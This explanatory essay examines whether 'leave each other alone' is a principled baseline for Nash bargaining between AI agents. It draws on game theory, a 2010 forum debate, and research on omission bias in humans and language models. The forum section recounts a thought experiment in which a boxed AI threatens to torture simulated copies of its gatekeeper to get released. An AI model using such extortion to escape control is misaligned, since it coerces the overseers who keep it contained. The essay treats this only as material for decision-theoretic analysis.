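# Whether the outcome in which agents ignore each other is a principled baseline for bargaining between AI agents

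## What a disagreement point is and why the choice of it matters

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement that each of them is free to refuse. A bargaining problem between two parties consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs the parties could reach by agreement, where a payoff is a number for how much a party values an outcome. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs they receive if they reach no agreement.

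The disagreement point is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. It shapes the terms of a deal even when the parties do agree, because an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any one party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing. Kıbrıs (2008) points out this asymmetry in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. So no party has a reason to accept less than its disagreement payoff, and each can judge an offer by how much it exceeds that payoff. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over the tariff that the country will charge on European goods while it prepares to join. If the talks fail, the country keeps its present tariff and stays outside the Union.

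Failure is easy to picture in that case. It is harder to picture when one party could respond to failed talks in several ways, such as taking something from the other, damaging it out of spite, or going back to its own affairs. The last option has obvious appeal as the meaning of "no deal". It corresponds to the non-interaction baseline, in which each agent acts without trying to influence, threaten or cooperate with the other. A baseline is any outcome from which one measures gains and losses, and a disagreement point is a baseline used in a bargaining formula. Whether the appeal of non-interaction rests on a principle matters to anyone who builds artificial agents that negotiate, because the formula needs a disagreement point and the choice of it changes the result.

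### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash gave bargaining theory its modern form. He worked it out as an undergraduate, for a course in international economics, before he knew that game theory existed, according to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash asked how much the opportunity to bargain should be worth to each of two rational people who have equal bargaining skill and know each other's preferences.

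His answer, the Nash bargaining solution, is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Suppose the disagreement point gives agent A the payoff a and agent B the payoff b. The parties should then settle on the feasible pair (x, y), with x at least a and y at least b, that makes

(x − a) × (y − b)

as large as possible.

Nash did not argue for the product directly. He listed conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only this one meets them all. In the modern wording that Kıbrıs uses, there are four:

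- Pareto optimality: no other feasible outcome is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: if the feasible set and the disagreement point look the same from both sides, both parties get the same payoff.
- Scale invariance: restating one party's payoffs on a different scale, as one restates Celsius in Fahrenheit, does not change which agreement the parties reach.
- Contraction independence, or independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options that the parties would not have chosen drop out, their choice stays the same.

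The fourth is controversial, and at least one rival solution grew out of the controversy.

The proof first uses scale invariance to shift and stretch both payoff scales until the disagreement point is at (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible outcome can then have payoffs that sum to more than 2, because otherwise some lottery between that outcome and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger set that is symmetric between the parties and has the line x + y = 2 as its upper edge. On the larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave only (1, 1). Returning to the original set removes only outcomes that were not chosen, so (1, 1) is still the solution. The disagreement payoffs are subtracted out in the first step, and none of the four conditions restricts what they may be.

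In 1950 Nash assigned the value zero to "no cooperation between the bargainers" and assumed that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. In one of his examples, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. If they don't trade, each keeps his own things. In the solution, Bill gives Jack everything but the box and Jack gives Bill everything but the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60.

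Under Nash's assumption, Bill cannot take or break Jack's pen, so without a deal they both keep what they have. The answer is the same whether one asks what the two would do for their own sakes without a deal, what they could threaten, what they have a right to, or what happens if they ignore each other. Without the assumption, these questions can have different answers.

### One example, two baselines

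The assumption fails in the following example with two agents, A and B. A's only possible move is to pay B, and B has four possible moves. The payoffs below are before any payment, in a unit that both agents value equally and that A can transfer to B one for one.

| B's move | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Grab | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Harm | 0 | 3 | 3 |
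| Help | 17 | 3 | 20 |

Compared with leaving A alone, grabbing lowers A's payoff by 3 and raises B's by only 1. Harming lowers A's payoff by 6 and B's by 1. Helping also lowers B's payoff by 1, but it raises A's by 11. Helping gives the highest total payoff, 20, so an efficient deal has B help and A pay for it, and the agents only have to agree on the price.

When the agents can pay each other, the Nash solution gives each one its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. The surplus S is the total gain from the best joint outcome over the disagreement point. Every efficient deal satisfies x + y = 20, so S = 20 − a − b. If A gains g, then B gains S − g, and the product g(S − g) is largest when g is half of S. Nash likewise concluded that two bargainers who share a currency make equal profits.

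With Leave alone as the disagreement point, the surplus is 10 and each agent gains 5, so the result is (11, 9) and A pays 6 for the help. With Grab as the disagreement point, the surplus is 12 and each agent gains 6, so the result is (9, 11) and A pays 8. B gives the same help in both cases and makes neither of these moves, but the choice between them as the disagreement point determines which agent gets more.

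Rearranging the formula gives A a final payoff of (20 + a − b)/2, so only the gap between the two disagreement payoffs matters. That gap is 2 in A's favour at Leave alone and 2 in B's favour at Grab. A fallback that is worse for B can therefore still raise B's final payoff, if it is worse for A by a larger amount.

The formula cannot account for an objection from A that grabbing is a kind of theft and should not affect the calculation. As Kıbrıs explains, two negotiations with the same feasible payoffs and the same disagreement point count as the same bargaining problem, however much they differ in other ways, and critics of cooperative game theory have objected to this. The disagreement point (3, 5) has the same effect whether B would steal from A or simply started out richer. Any moral difference between those cases has to be considered earlier, when someone chooses the disagreement point.

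### Who supplies the disagreement point

In Nash's framework, the person who models the negotiation specifies the disagreement point. Kıbrıs makes this step explicit. The researcher first lists the possible agreements and then determines what disagreement would lead to. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) likewise refers to a "pre-determined 'disagreement point'" in Nash's models.

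The gap is most awkward for agents that never talk. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, models compromise between agents in causally disconnected parts of the universe, who can only reason about one another. He includes the disagreement point in the definition of the game and at first takes it as given, but he concedes that it is unclear what the outcome without a compromise should be. Because these agents never negotiate, one can't identify that outcome by looking at what happens when talks break down.

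A textbook treatment offers a menu. Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, lists three possibilities:

- each party's minmax value, which is the payoff it can be sure of even if the other party does its utmost to hurt it;
- a focal Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither party gains by departing alone and which outside circumstances make the natural one to expect;
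- a point that follows from rational threats.

In the running example, A's minmax value is 0 because B can harm A, and B's is 5 because A cannot stop B from grabbing. No single move by B produces the pair (0, 5), but the formula still works with it as the disagreement point and gives (7.5, 12.5). In the only equilibrium, B grabs and A pays nothing, which again leads to (9, 11). Narahari's options for the disagreement point include the outcome in which the agents ignore each other only when that outcome is an equilibrium. Here it is not, because B does better by grabbing.

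An outside option, which a player can take by leaving the talks, can affect a deal differently from a disagreement payoff of the same size. Binmore and colleagues analyse two impatient players who take turns proposing how to split a dollar. If the players are equally patient and the offers follow one another quickly, they split the dollar almost evenly. Suppose one player has an outside option worth 30 cents. If those 30 cents were the disagreement payoff, the Nash solution would give that player 65 cents. In the alternating-offers model the player still gets about 50, because nobody believes a threat to leave for 30 cents when staying brings more. An outside option worth 60 cents does change the deal, but the player gets 60 cents, compared with 80 under the Nash solution if the outside option were the disagreement payoff.

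So even a real and available alternative need not serve as the disagreement point. In this model, the disagreement point is what the players receive while they continue to disagree. In the running example, we would therefore look at what B does to A while they are still haggling over the price, rather than at what B does after the talks.

Nash returned to the problem in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), which extends the theory to situations in which threats can play a role and assumes that the parties can make enforceable agreements. In the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published, the economist John Harsanyi described Nash's 1950 paper as a solution for fixed threats and the later one as a solution for variable threats. *Endogenous bargaining power*, by Esteban and Sákovics, uses a function that assigns a disagreement point to each feasible set, on the idea that the terms of a deal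 depend on how an open conflict would turn out. Both proposals base the disagreement point, which the 1950 paper left open, on some form of conflict rather than on two agents leaving each other alone.

How much the choice of disagreement point matters depends partly on what the bargaining solution is for. Kıbrıs distinguishes a positive reading, on which the solution describes what bargainers will agree on, from a normative one, on which it recommends a settlement as an arbitrator would. If the solution is a prediction, the disagreement point has to be whatever the parties expect to happen if bargaining fails. An arbitrator may instead exclude Grab on the ground that B ought not to do it. Someone could defend the non-interaction baseline on either reading, but a positive defence would need evidence about how agents behave, while a normative one would need an argument about how they should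 behave.

### A default that reverses the decision

In the running example, the baseline changes only the price, but in other cases it can also change what the parties decide to do. An online discussion of "deep democracy", roughly the idea that collective decisions should give weight to many moral outlooks, includes a numerical example of this.

Suppose we use Nash bargaining between two worldviews to choose between two options. On the impartial worldview, suffering matters everywhere, in proportion to its amount. On the local worldview, even immense suffering doesn't matter if it is far away. Relative to the status quo, Option 1 is worth 2 on the impartial worldview and 10 on the local one, and Option 2 is worth 4 and 6. The products are 20 and 24, so Nash bargaining favours Option 2 if the status quo is the default. Suppose the default is instead the worst possible outcome, which is 10,000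 units worse than the status quo on the impartial worldview but only 2 units worse on the local one. Option 1 is then worth 10,002 and 12, and Option 2 is worth 10,004 and 8. The products are about 120,000 and 80,000, so Nash bargaining now favours Option 1, even though the options haven't changed.

The reversal happens because the product of the gains depends on proportional changes. Measured from the status quo, switching from Option 1 to Option 2 doubles the impartial worldview's gain and cuts the local worldview's gain by 40 percent, so the product rises (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Measured from the worst outcome, the same switch raises the impartial worldview's gain by only 0.02 percent and cuts the local one's by a third, so the product falls. The worldview with the most to lose from the worst outcome therefore has almost no influence over a choice between two options that both avoid it. Letting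 the worldviews agree on a lottery between the options does not remove the problem. The solution relative to the status quo then gives Option 2 a 75 percent chance, but the solution relative to the worst outcome is still Option 1 for certain.

The disagreement point can even determine whether there is anything to bargain about. Suppose several worldviews share a budget, and if they fail to agree, each spends its own share as it likes. Often each can find a project that suits it very well, so no compromise would be better for all of them than spending separately. If the disagreement point is instead a neutral zero point, compromises are easy to find, but many of the worldviews would prefer to spend their own share.

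### Decision theories and counterfactuals

"What would happen without an agreement" is a counterfactual, a description of what would happen if the facts were different. Decision theorists disagree about which counterfactuals should guide a choice, and three of their positions are relevant to choosing the baseline.

An agent that follows causal decision theory takes the action whose effects it expects to be best. It holds fixed its beliefs about everything the action cannot influence, which can include other agents' choices.

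An agent that follows evidential decision theory estimates how good the world is likely to be given that it takes each action, then chooses the action with the highest estimate. It considers what its choice would indicate about the world as well as what it would cause.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that an agent should follow the policy that would have been best to adopt before it learned which situation it is in. A policy specifies an action for every situation that might arise. An updateless agent may therefore accept a loss in the situation it faces if a policy that includes the loss was the best one in advance.

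Treutlein illustrates the evidential view with two artificial agents that have identical source code and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. On the usual version of causal decision theory, each agent defects because its choice doesn't affect its twin's. An evidential agent cooperates because its own cooperation is strong evidence that its twin cooperates too. An updateless agent also cooperates, because cooperating with a copy is the best policy for a program that both players run.

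### The candidates

Nash left the choice of disagreement point open, and there are four candidate baselines. The non-interaction baseline is Leave alone, at (6, 4), and participants in a 2010 exchange disputed whether it is an obvious choice or a human habit. No-deal play is what each agent would do for its own sake if no agreement were possible, which for B means Grab, at (3, 5). The threat point is the disagreement point that results when each agent chooses its fallback action to improve its bargaining position. An entitlement baseline gives each agent what it has a right to, so in the example it depends on who owns the 3 units that A would lose to a grab. Some division rules barely use a baseline, such as the ROSE value (Random-Order Surplus Extraction), under which an agent does not get a larger share by being able to harm others at no loss to itself.

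## The 2010 dispute: an obvious baseline or a human habit

The dispute over whether non-interaction is an obvious baseline began in the comments on a thought experiment posted on an online forum in February 2010. In it, an artificial intelligence is confined to a box and can communicate only through a text terminal with a man named Dave, who can let it out. The AI tells Dave that if he refuses, it will create several million perfect conscious copies of him and torture each one for a thousand subjective years. It adds that the copies will be in exactly the situation he is in now, and asks how certain he is that he is outside the box.

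One commenter would press the reset button every time, and so expected never to face the situation. An AI that could simulate this person accurately could also foresee the refusal, so it would have no reason to make the threat. A second commenter, who later defended the non-interaction baseline, replied that the AI could say it had already simulated Dave and had tortured or spared the copies depending on what the simulation did, in which case pressing reset would be too late to help anyone.

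The second commenter thought the problem was general. A friendly AI, the forum's term for an AI whose goals are good for people, cares about simulated people, so anyone who can create and torture them can extort it. A paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, seemed to lack this weakness. If so, caring about people is a handicap in negotiations with an AI that doesn't.

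The first commenter replied with the rule to ignore all threats of blackmail but respond to offers of positive-sum trades, which leave both sides better off. The rule seemed obviously correct to the commenter, who admitted not knowing how to derive it. The derivation would need parts of updateless decision theory, and of the closely related timeless decision theory, that nobody had yet worked out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later applied the same idea to the design of agents. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes his remark that an agent benefits from a built-in capacity to respond to positive-sum offers, but not from one to respond to threats.

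To follow the rule, an agent has to tell threats from trades. Another participant suggested distinguishing them by motive. Suppose an AI has created a billion beings, is torturing them, and offers to stop for good in return for something. Under the rule, the agent should refuse if the AI began the torture to extract a concession, but if the AI began because it enjoys torture, its offer to stop is a positive-sum trade. Someone replied, accepting the distinction, that the AI might have decided a billion years ago to enjoy something so as to have better material for blackmail. The motive test therefore depends on what the AI would have done, and even what it would have wanted, if it had had nobody to influence, which already comes close to defining a baseline.

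### A hundred paperclips, or nine hundred fewer

The sceptic first denied that a paperclip maximiser is immune to extortion, and referred to *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, a thought experiment in which humans who cooperate sacrifice a billion lives to produce 2 paperclips. The paperclip agent feels no pleasure when it gains paperclips and no hurt when it loses them, but it prefers more to fewer, and the sceptic argued that an extortionist needs only a preference. The extortionist picks two possible actions, one worse for the maximiser than the other, and makes the choice between them depend on whether the maximiser cooperates. By this argument, a threat not to make a paperclip would also work.

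The rule's author answered that the two AIs are in the same position. In the author's view, a wise friendly AI ignores threats of torture, and a wise paperclip maximiser ignores threats to destroy paperclips but listens carefully to offers to make new ones.

The sceptic conceded part of this, agreeing that a difference in value between two options is not enough to recommend a proposal. But the answer assumed that destroying paperclips is a harm and making them is a benefit, and the sceptic saw no baseline that sorts deals this way. One can restate an offer to make 100 paperclips as a threat to make 900 fewer than one could.

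To see how the restatement works, suppose the friendly AI has enough steel for 1,000 paperclips. It tells the maximiser that it will make 100 in return for a favour, and none otherwise. The table compares both results with four baselines. By the standard definitions, an offer is a proposal to make the recipient better off than the baseline if it complies, and a threat is a proposal to make it worse off than the baseline unless it complies.

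| Paperclips at the baseline | Maximiser complies (100 made) | Maximiser refuses (0 made) | What the proposal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 | 0 | An offer |
| 50 | +50 | −50 | An offer and a threat |
| 100 | 0 | −100 | A threat |
| 1,000 | −900 | −1,000 | A threat |

In every row, the maximiser gets 100 more paperclips by complying than by refusing. A maximiser that picks the better of the two results will therefore comply whatever the baseline is. One that follows the rule will comply in the first row and refuse in the last two, although the steel, the favour and the paperclips are the same throughout. In the second row, which is the most realistic, it is unclear what the rule requires. If the friendly AI was going to make 50 paperclips anyway for its own filing, its proposal both adds 50 and puts the original 50 at risk.

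The same restatement works in the running example. Suppose B offers to help A for a payment of 6, which would leave A with 11. If the baseline is Leave alone, where A has 6, A gains 5 by accepting and loses nothing by refusing. But A has 17 if the baseline is free help, so A loses 6 by accepting and 11 by refusing, and B is extorting payment for something A was supposed to have already.

The sceptic concluded that "positive-sum" is only a rule of thumb for a condition that an acceptable deal must meet. The sceptic also offered a different explanation, that an agent can turn down a proposal because the other side has the power to offer something better. On this account, a maximiser that rejects 100 paperclips because 1,000 are possible is doing the same kind of thing as one that rejects a threat.

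### The defender's definition

The defender replied that there is an obvious baseline, non-interaction, in which each party goes about its own business and does not try to influence, threaten or cooperate with the other. In the paperclip case, the friendly AI builds as many paperclips as it would if the other side were not a paperclip maximiser. The defender added that they had not thought through whether this baseline can be defined rigorously.

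The definition is good enough for the paperclip restatement. A friendly AI with no paperclip maximiser to deal with would have no reason to turn all that steel into paperclips, so it would make none, or a few for its own use. The baseline is therefore close to 0, and the promise of 100 is an offer. The promise would be a threat to make 900 fewer only if the friendly AI would otherwise have made 1,000, and it wouldn't have. So the sceptic was wrong if the claim was that nobody could state a baseline that classifies this deal as an offer or a threat. In later comments, the sceptic asked the harder question of why anyone should use this baseline rather than another.

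The caveat in brackets matters a good deal. The defender had given a general description and a more specific test for paperclips. The sceptic then offered another test, as a special case in which the idea could be made rigorous. In this test, one treats both agents as creatures and considers how the first would behave if the second disappeared. The two tests give the same result for the friendly AI's paperclips but different results in the running example.

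Suppose A disappears along with everything it owns. B then has nothing to grab and gets 4. If B disappears instead, A gets 6. These payoffs are the Leave alone outcome, and if they are the disagreement point, A pays 6 for B's help. Now suppose A stays but has different goals, as in the paperclip test. B still gains 1 by grabbing, whatever A wants, so B grabs. The disagreement point is then (3, 5), and A pays 8.

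The general description doesn't settle which test is right. B grabs only because it wants what A has, not to influence, threaten or cooperate with A, but few people would say that a thief is going about his own business.

The defender's own case has the same difficulty once we ask what the maximiser would do at the baseline. A paperclip maximiser, as people usually imagine it, would turn anything within reach into paperclips, including cities and the people in them, without wanting to influence anybody. If that counts as minding its own business, the friendly AI does terribly at the baseline, and a proposal to spare the cities in return for steel is an offer. If it doesn't, something has to determine which matter belongs to the maximiser, and the baseline becomes a claim about property. The defender could add such a claim, but much of the argument would then depend on it.

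The paperclip test is also incomplete because it doesn't specify what replaces the paperclip maximiser. If the replacement were a staple maximiser, the friendly AI might make staples for it as part of a bargain. There would still be 0 paperclips, but the two would hardly be ignoring each other. The replacement would have to be something with no wishes worth bargaining over, which brings the test closer to the disappearance version.

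### The hostage argument

The defender then used the baseline to restate the original worry. An unfriendly AI can push a friendly AI's utility, the measure of how well its goals are met, much further below the baseline than the friendly AI can push the unfriendly one's. The defender compared this to a negotiation in which one side holds 100 hostages and the other holds 1. Among humans, the side with more hostages clearly has the advantage. The defender would have been glad to learn that superintelligent agents escape this problem, but thought that anyone who claimed this had a large burden of proof.

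Another branch of the discussion was about where the difference in power might come from. If the friendly AI makes a paperclip and then melts it, the maximiser is no worse off than before. To harm the maximiser, the friendly AI would have to invade its territory. But the maximiser can create and torture simulated people in its own territory. The friendly AI's territory has no paperclips at the baseline, so the number there can't fall, while there is no such limit on how much suffering the maximiser can add in its own.

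Several replies showed that the defender's asymmetry is plausible for some maximiser goals and not for others. If the maximiser counts only the paperclips that exist at the end of the universe, it may not mind the melting, apart from the wasted energy. If it values each paperclip for every second that it exists, then paperclips that are made and later melted still benefit it, and it might even feign panic to encourage more of them. If a bent paperclip counts for less than a straight one, but is still too much like a paperclip for the maximiser to melt down, then bending paperclips is a useful threat. The asymmetry also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the 1,000 paperclips that the friendly AI could make, the friendly AI can leave the maximiser 1,000 below it by doing nothing.

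The sceptic objected that the two agents' utilities are not comparable, so it makes no sense to say that one can fall further than the other. The sceptic also doubted that having more hostages brings an advantage if the agents meet only once, nothing outside the deal depends on the result, and neither has any sympathy for the other. On this view, talk of hostages brings in intuitions from human negotiations where those conditions don't hold.

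We can check this with the Nash bargaining solution. Let X be the side that holds 100 hostages and Y the side that holds one. Suppose that nobody goes free if the talks fail, that the hostages are of no use to their captors, and that each side values the return of each of its own people at 1. If the sides can trade only hostages, the solution is to release everyone. X then gains 1 and Y gains 100, so the product of their gains is 100. If X released only 50, the product would be 50. X gets back only its one person, so it gains nothing from holding 99 extra hostages.

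The result changes if the sides can also pay each other. Suppose each side values one unit of money as much as the return of one of its people. The total gain is now 101, each side gets 50.5, and Y has to pay X 49.5 as well as release its hostage. This calculation needs only something both sides can use and each side's own rate of exchange between that thing and its people, so it doesn't require comparing the two sides' utilities. Energy and raw materials would probably work for two AIs. The sceptic was therefore right that the lopsided count isn't proof by itself, but the defender's worry still applies when the sides can pay each other, which is where it matters most.

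However, the hostage argument gives little support to the non-interaction baseline. In the calculation above, the disagreement point is continued captivity. If it were non-interaction, there would be no hostages, and Y would have all 100 of its people without giving anything up, so it would reject a deal that left it 49.5 worse off. Likewise, if the disagreement point in the running example is Leave alone, A and B settle on (11, 9) whether B can harm A by 6 or by 600. The power to push someone below the baseline is an advantage only when the baseline is not the disagreement point. The defender used non-interaction as the zero from which to measure harm, but the worry was that some other outcome would set the terms of the deal.

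### When to refuse a small gain

The sceptic instead explained refusals without any baseline. One expected paperclip is better than none, so, all else being equal, the maximiser should accept any offer that beats refusing, however small. It has a reason to refuse only if its policy of refusing leads the other side to offer more.

In the running example, suppose B asks for 10 in return for its help and will otherwise leave A alone. A would end up with 7 if it paid and 6 if it didn't. If refusing changes nothing else, A should pay. But suppose A's policy is to turn down any deal that leaves it with less than 11, and B can predict this. B then does best to ask for 6, because it ends up with 9 instead of the 4 it would get without a deal. A has resisted the higher price without deciding whether it was a threat.

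The defender objected to the claim that the size of a gain doesn't matter, and cited the Shapley value as a counterexample. This division rule assigns each party the average of what it adds to the total, taken over every order in which the parties could join. The sceptic replied that such a division is not a choice with all else equal, and that when all else is equal, a better outcome is trivially better. The sceptic had the stronger argument, since a rule for dividing a total doesn't imply that an agent should reject a final offer that would improve its position.

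The Shapley value doesn't support the defender's baseline either, because calculating it requires knowing what each party would have on its own. If A would have 6 and B would have 4, A adds 6 when it joins first and 16 when it joins second, so it receives the average, 11. If the figures are 3 and 5, as they are when B grabs, A adds 3 or 15 and receives 9. These payoffs are the same as under the Nash solution, and they depend on the baseline in the same way.

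But the sceptic's account explains only why a policy of refusing can benefit an agent, not how much the agent should hold out for. Suppose A refuses any deal that leaves it with less than 11, and B refuses any deal that leaves it with less than 13. Their demands add up to 24 and only 20 is available, so B never helps and both lose. A shared baseline would prevent this. If both agents start from (6, 4) and split the surplus equally, their demands are 11 and 9, which add up to exactly 20. Anyone who wants to do without the baseline needs another way to make the demands compatible, and nobody in the discussion proposed one.

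### What singles the baseline out

The sceptic's more basic objection was that the other agent has not disappeared, so why should what would happen if it had be the baseline for reality? The sceptic suspected that the defender was relying on a human intuition that doing nothing is the default strategy, and thought that the concept had no relevance in decision theory.

The defender answered that the baseline describes what reality would be after some "counterfactual surgery", and that this doesn't disqualify it. This seems right as a reply to that form of the objection. Whenever two parties reach a deal, their disagreement point is an outcome that didn't happen. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack trade their things, and the solution measures their gains from what they would have had without trading. The sceptic's explanation of refusals also relies on a counterfactual, because it depends on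 what B would have asked for if A had followed a different policy. If being counterfactual were a fault, it would rule out every candidate baseline and the sceptic's alternative too.

Showing that non-interaction is eligible as a baseline doesn't explain why it should be chosen. The defender admitted to not being entirely sure why it qualifies, except that it seemed intuitively obvious. The defender would accept it if the sceptic's intuitions differed, and offered to report back if anything more turned up.

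The sceptic agreed that non-interaction feels like a baseline, as one would expect given the special place of inaction in human decision-making. But the sceptic couldn't see anything in a formal decision problem that distinguishes it from all the other counterfactuals. The sceptic also doubted the very idea of a baseline. A later post on the same forum raised a similar question about the concept of blackmail.

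To answer this, the defender would have to name a property that Leave alone has and Grab, Harm and Help lack, without using words such as "default" or "own business" that assume the conclusion. The property would also have to matter to agents that don't share human intuitions. For example, agents who measure from non-interaction might make more deals or face fewer threats. Either would be a reason to adopt the baseline, but the defender argued for neither.

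The sceptic's diagnosis that the intuition comes from a peculiarity of human psychology also needs support, and nobody offered evidence for it. Even if the diagnosis is right, the intuition might still be a good solution to a problem that any bargainer has, and a habit that helped humans reach agreements could be worth copying. To show that it is only a habit, the sceptic would have to show that agents without it do just as well. The sceptic's doubt also isn't a reason to prefer any rival baseline. Someone who starts from what B would do for its own sake, or from the worst that B could threaten, also has to explain why that counterfactual is the right one to use.

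## Why inaction feels like the natural reference point

The sceptic in the 2010 exchange suspected that non-interaction seems obvious only because people treat doing nothing as the default, but cited no evidence. By then, psychologists had spent about twenty years studying a closely related tendency called omission bias, in which people judge harm caused by action more severely than equal harm allowed by inaction.

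A person with this bias would see B's moves in the running example much as the defender did. B could raise A's payoff to 17 by helping. Leaving A alone gives A 11 less than that, and grabbing lowers A's payoff by only 3 more. Yet only Grab looks like an injury, which makes sense if one measures both moves from the outcome in which B does nothing.

### Omission bias in people

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave 57 students two stories about someone who wants to cause harm. In the first, John, a club tennis player, is about to play the professional Ivan Lendl in a final and knows that Lendl is allergic to the pepper in the house salad dressing. John either recommends the dressing or says nothing while Lendl orders it. In the second, Ellen, who witnessed a car accident, either lies to the police to protect the guilty driver or tells them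 nothing. The students rated the immorality of each ending on a 100-point scale. They saw the endings side by side so that they would understand that the intention was the same.

In the tennis story, 37 students (65 percent) rated silence as less bad than recommending the dressing. In the accident story, 39 (68 percent) rated silence as less bad than lying. Among the students who drew the distinction, the ratings differed by about 28 points on average, and almost nobody rated silence as worse. One student thought Ellen should have spoken up but had a right to "mind her own business", which is nearly the phrase the defender used for the non-interaction baseline.

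A later experiment in the same paper tests more directly whether people treat inaction as a baseline. Forty-eight people rated medical decisions from −100 to 100, where 0 meant neither good nor bad. In one version, an infection carried a 20 percent risk of brain damage and the treatment a 15 percent risk. In the other, the risks were reversed. Averaged over both versions, doing nothing scored 16 points higher than treating. Spranca and colleagues expected that people who take inaction as their reference point would tend to rate it 0. Participants gave inaction that rating in 18 of 288 cases, against 7 for treatment. The difference is statistically significant, but people seldom rated inaction at exactly 0.

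If people do measure from inaction, loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, could explain part of the bias. Harm from an action then counts as a loss, while harm from an omission counts only as a missed gain. But loss aversion can't be the whole explanation, because in 19 of 144 comparisons people preferred doing nothing even though it carried the higher risk. They made the opposite mistake, preferring a riskier treatment, in only 3.

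The result most relevant to the 2010 dispute comes from a story about a soldier who hopes to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. In one ending, the antenna already points the wrong way and he leaves it alone. In another, he is blocking the antenna and doesn't move. Both are omissions, but in the first the message would have been lost even if he had been somewhere else. Of 27 people, 14 thought the second was worse, and none thought the first was. The split was the same for two endings in which he acts. Fourteen people thought it worse to turn the antenna away than to step back from an antenna that worked only while he stood beside it, and none thought the reverse.

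So about half of these people cared whether the harm would have happened if the soldier had been absent, even when the comparison was between two omissions or two actions. The sceptic's proposed test for non-interaction uses almost the same counterfactual, namely how one agent would behave if the other disappeared. This is good evidence that the idea comes easily to people, but weaker evidence for a universal instinct, since Spranca and colleagues note that in most of their experiments most participants did not distinguish omissions from actions.

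Later work has largely confirmed the bias. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and accident stories with 313 people online, showing each person only one ending per story. People still rated the harmful actions as more immoral, by 0.45 standard deviations in one story and 0.47 in the other. They also thought John and Ellen intended the harm more when they acted, so assumptions about motive may account for some of the difference, a possibility the original design was meant to rule out. A preregistered meta-analysis of 21 samples, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), gives an average effect of 0.45 (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), with some signs of publication bias. The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgments of morality and blame.

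Inaction can also differ from non-interaction. Suppose B has already set up an automatic transfer that will carry out the grab unless B cancels it. Doing nothing now leads to (3, 5), and B has to act to leave A alone. Someone who measures from inaction would take Grab as the reference point and see cancelling the transfer as a favour to A. Omission bias can therefore explain the appeal of non-interaction only where the agents are already leaving each other alone.

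### Whether language models share the bias

If only humans preferred inaction, a baseline that rests on that preference might mean little to artificial agents. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2024) compared several language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and more often than people did. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, gave the same result, the second using everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

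The effect is clearest in questions about helping others, such as whether to quit a job that you hate but that benefits many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people and the four models both chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action. When it required none, people still chose it about half the time, but the models chose it 99.25 percent of the time on average.

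The models' omission bias seems to come from fine-tuning rather than from the human writing they learned from, according to the last study by Cheung and colleagues. The study compared three versions of Llama 3.1, as Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had a strong omission bias. The version with no fine-tuning did not, although it had learned from the same text, and neither did one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This is only one family of models, but the result suggests that developers can add or remove the bias through training.

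Newer results vary a lot between models. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents 218 dilemmas, each in two versions where inaction leads to opposite results. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend who could end its suffering either waits to be told or is about to go ahead. A model that neither asks the friend to act in the first version nor stops the friend in the second can't be basing both choices on a view about what should happen to the deer. Gemma 3 12B chose inaction in both versions of 55 percent of the dilemmas, compared with 18 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each of three model families, the larger model did this less often than the smaller one. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49 percent at 8 billion parameters to 11 percent at 70 billion.

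These rates probably overstate how common the bias is, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which a model's answer changed when it was prompted to reason from different schools of ethics. On dilemmas drawn at random from the larger pool, the average rate for the eight main models was 17 percent instead of 30. Some models also err in the other direction. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose to act in both versions of 23 percent of the dilemmas. GPT-4o, one of the models that Cheung and colleagues had tested, chose inaction in both versions 6 percent of the time and action in both 9 percent of the time.

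The measure also has a problem: inaction corresponds to the answer "no" in all of these dilemmas, so a model that tends to say "no" will appear to prefer inaction. Cheung and colleagues also found a tendency to say "no". Across 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models, Huang (2026) traced the largest apparent yes-no biases almost entirely to the answer word and its position on the page (*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*). Several of the newest models had the opposite problem, seeming consistent when the question was reversed while still favoring a particular verdict.

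The sceptic's contrast between human intuitions and the reasoning of artificial agents is therefore too simple for today's agents. Some seem to favour inaction more than people do, and others hardly favour it at all. But a model's answers to a dilemma about a deer may not predict how it would choose a disagreement point.

### What happens when language models bargain

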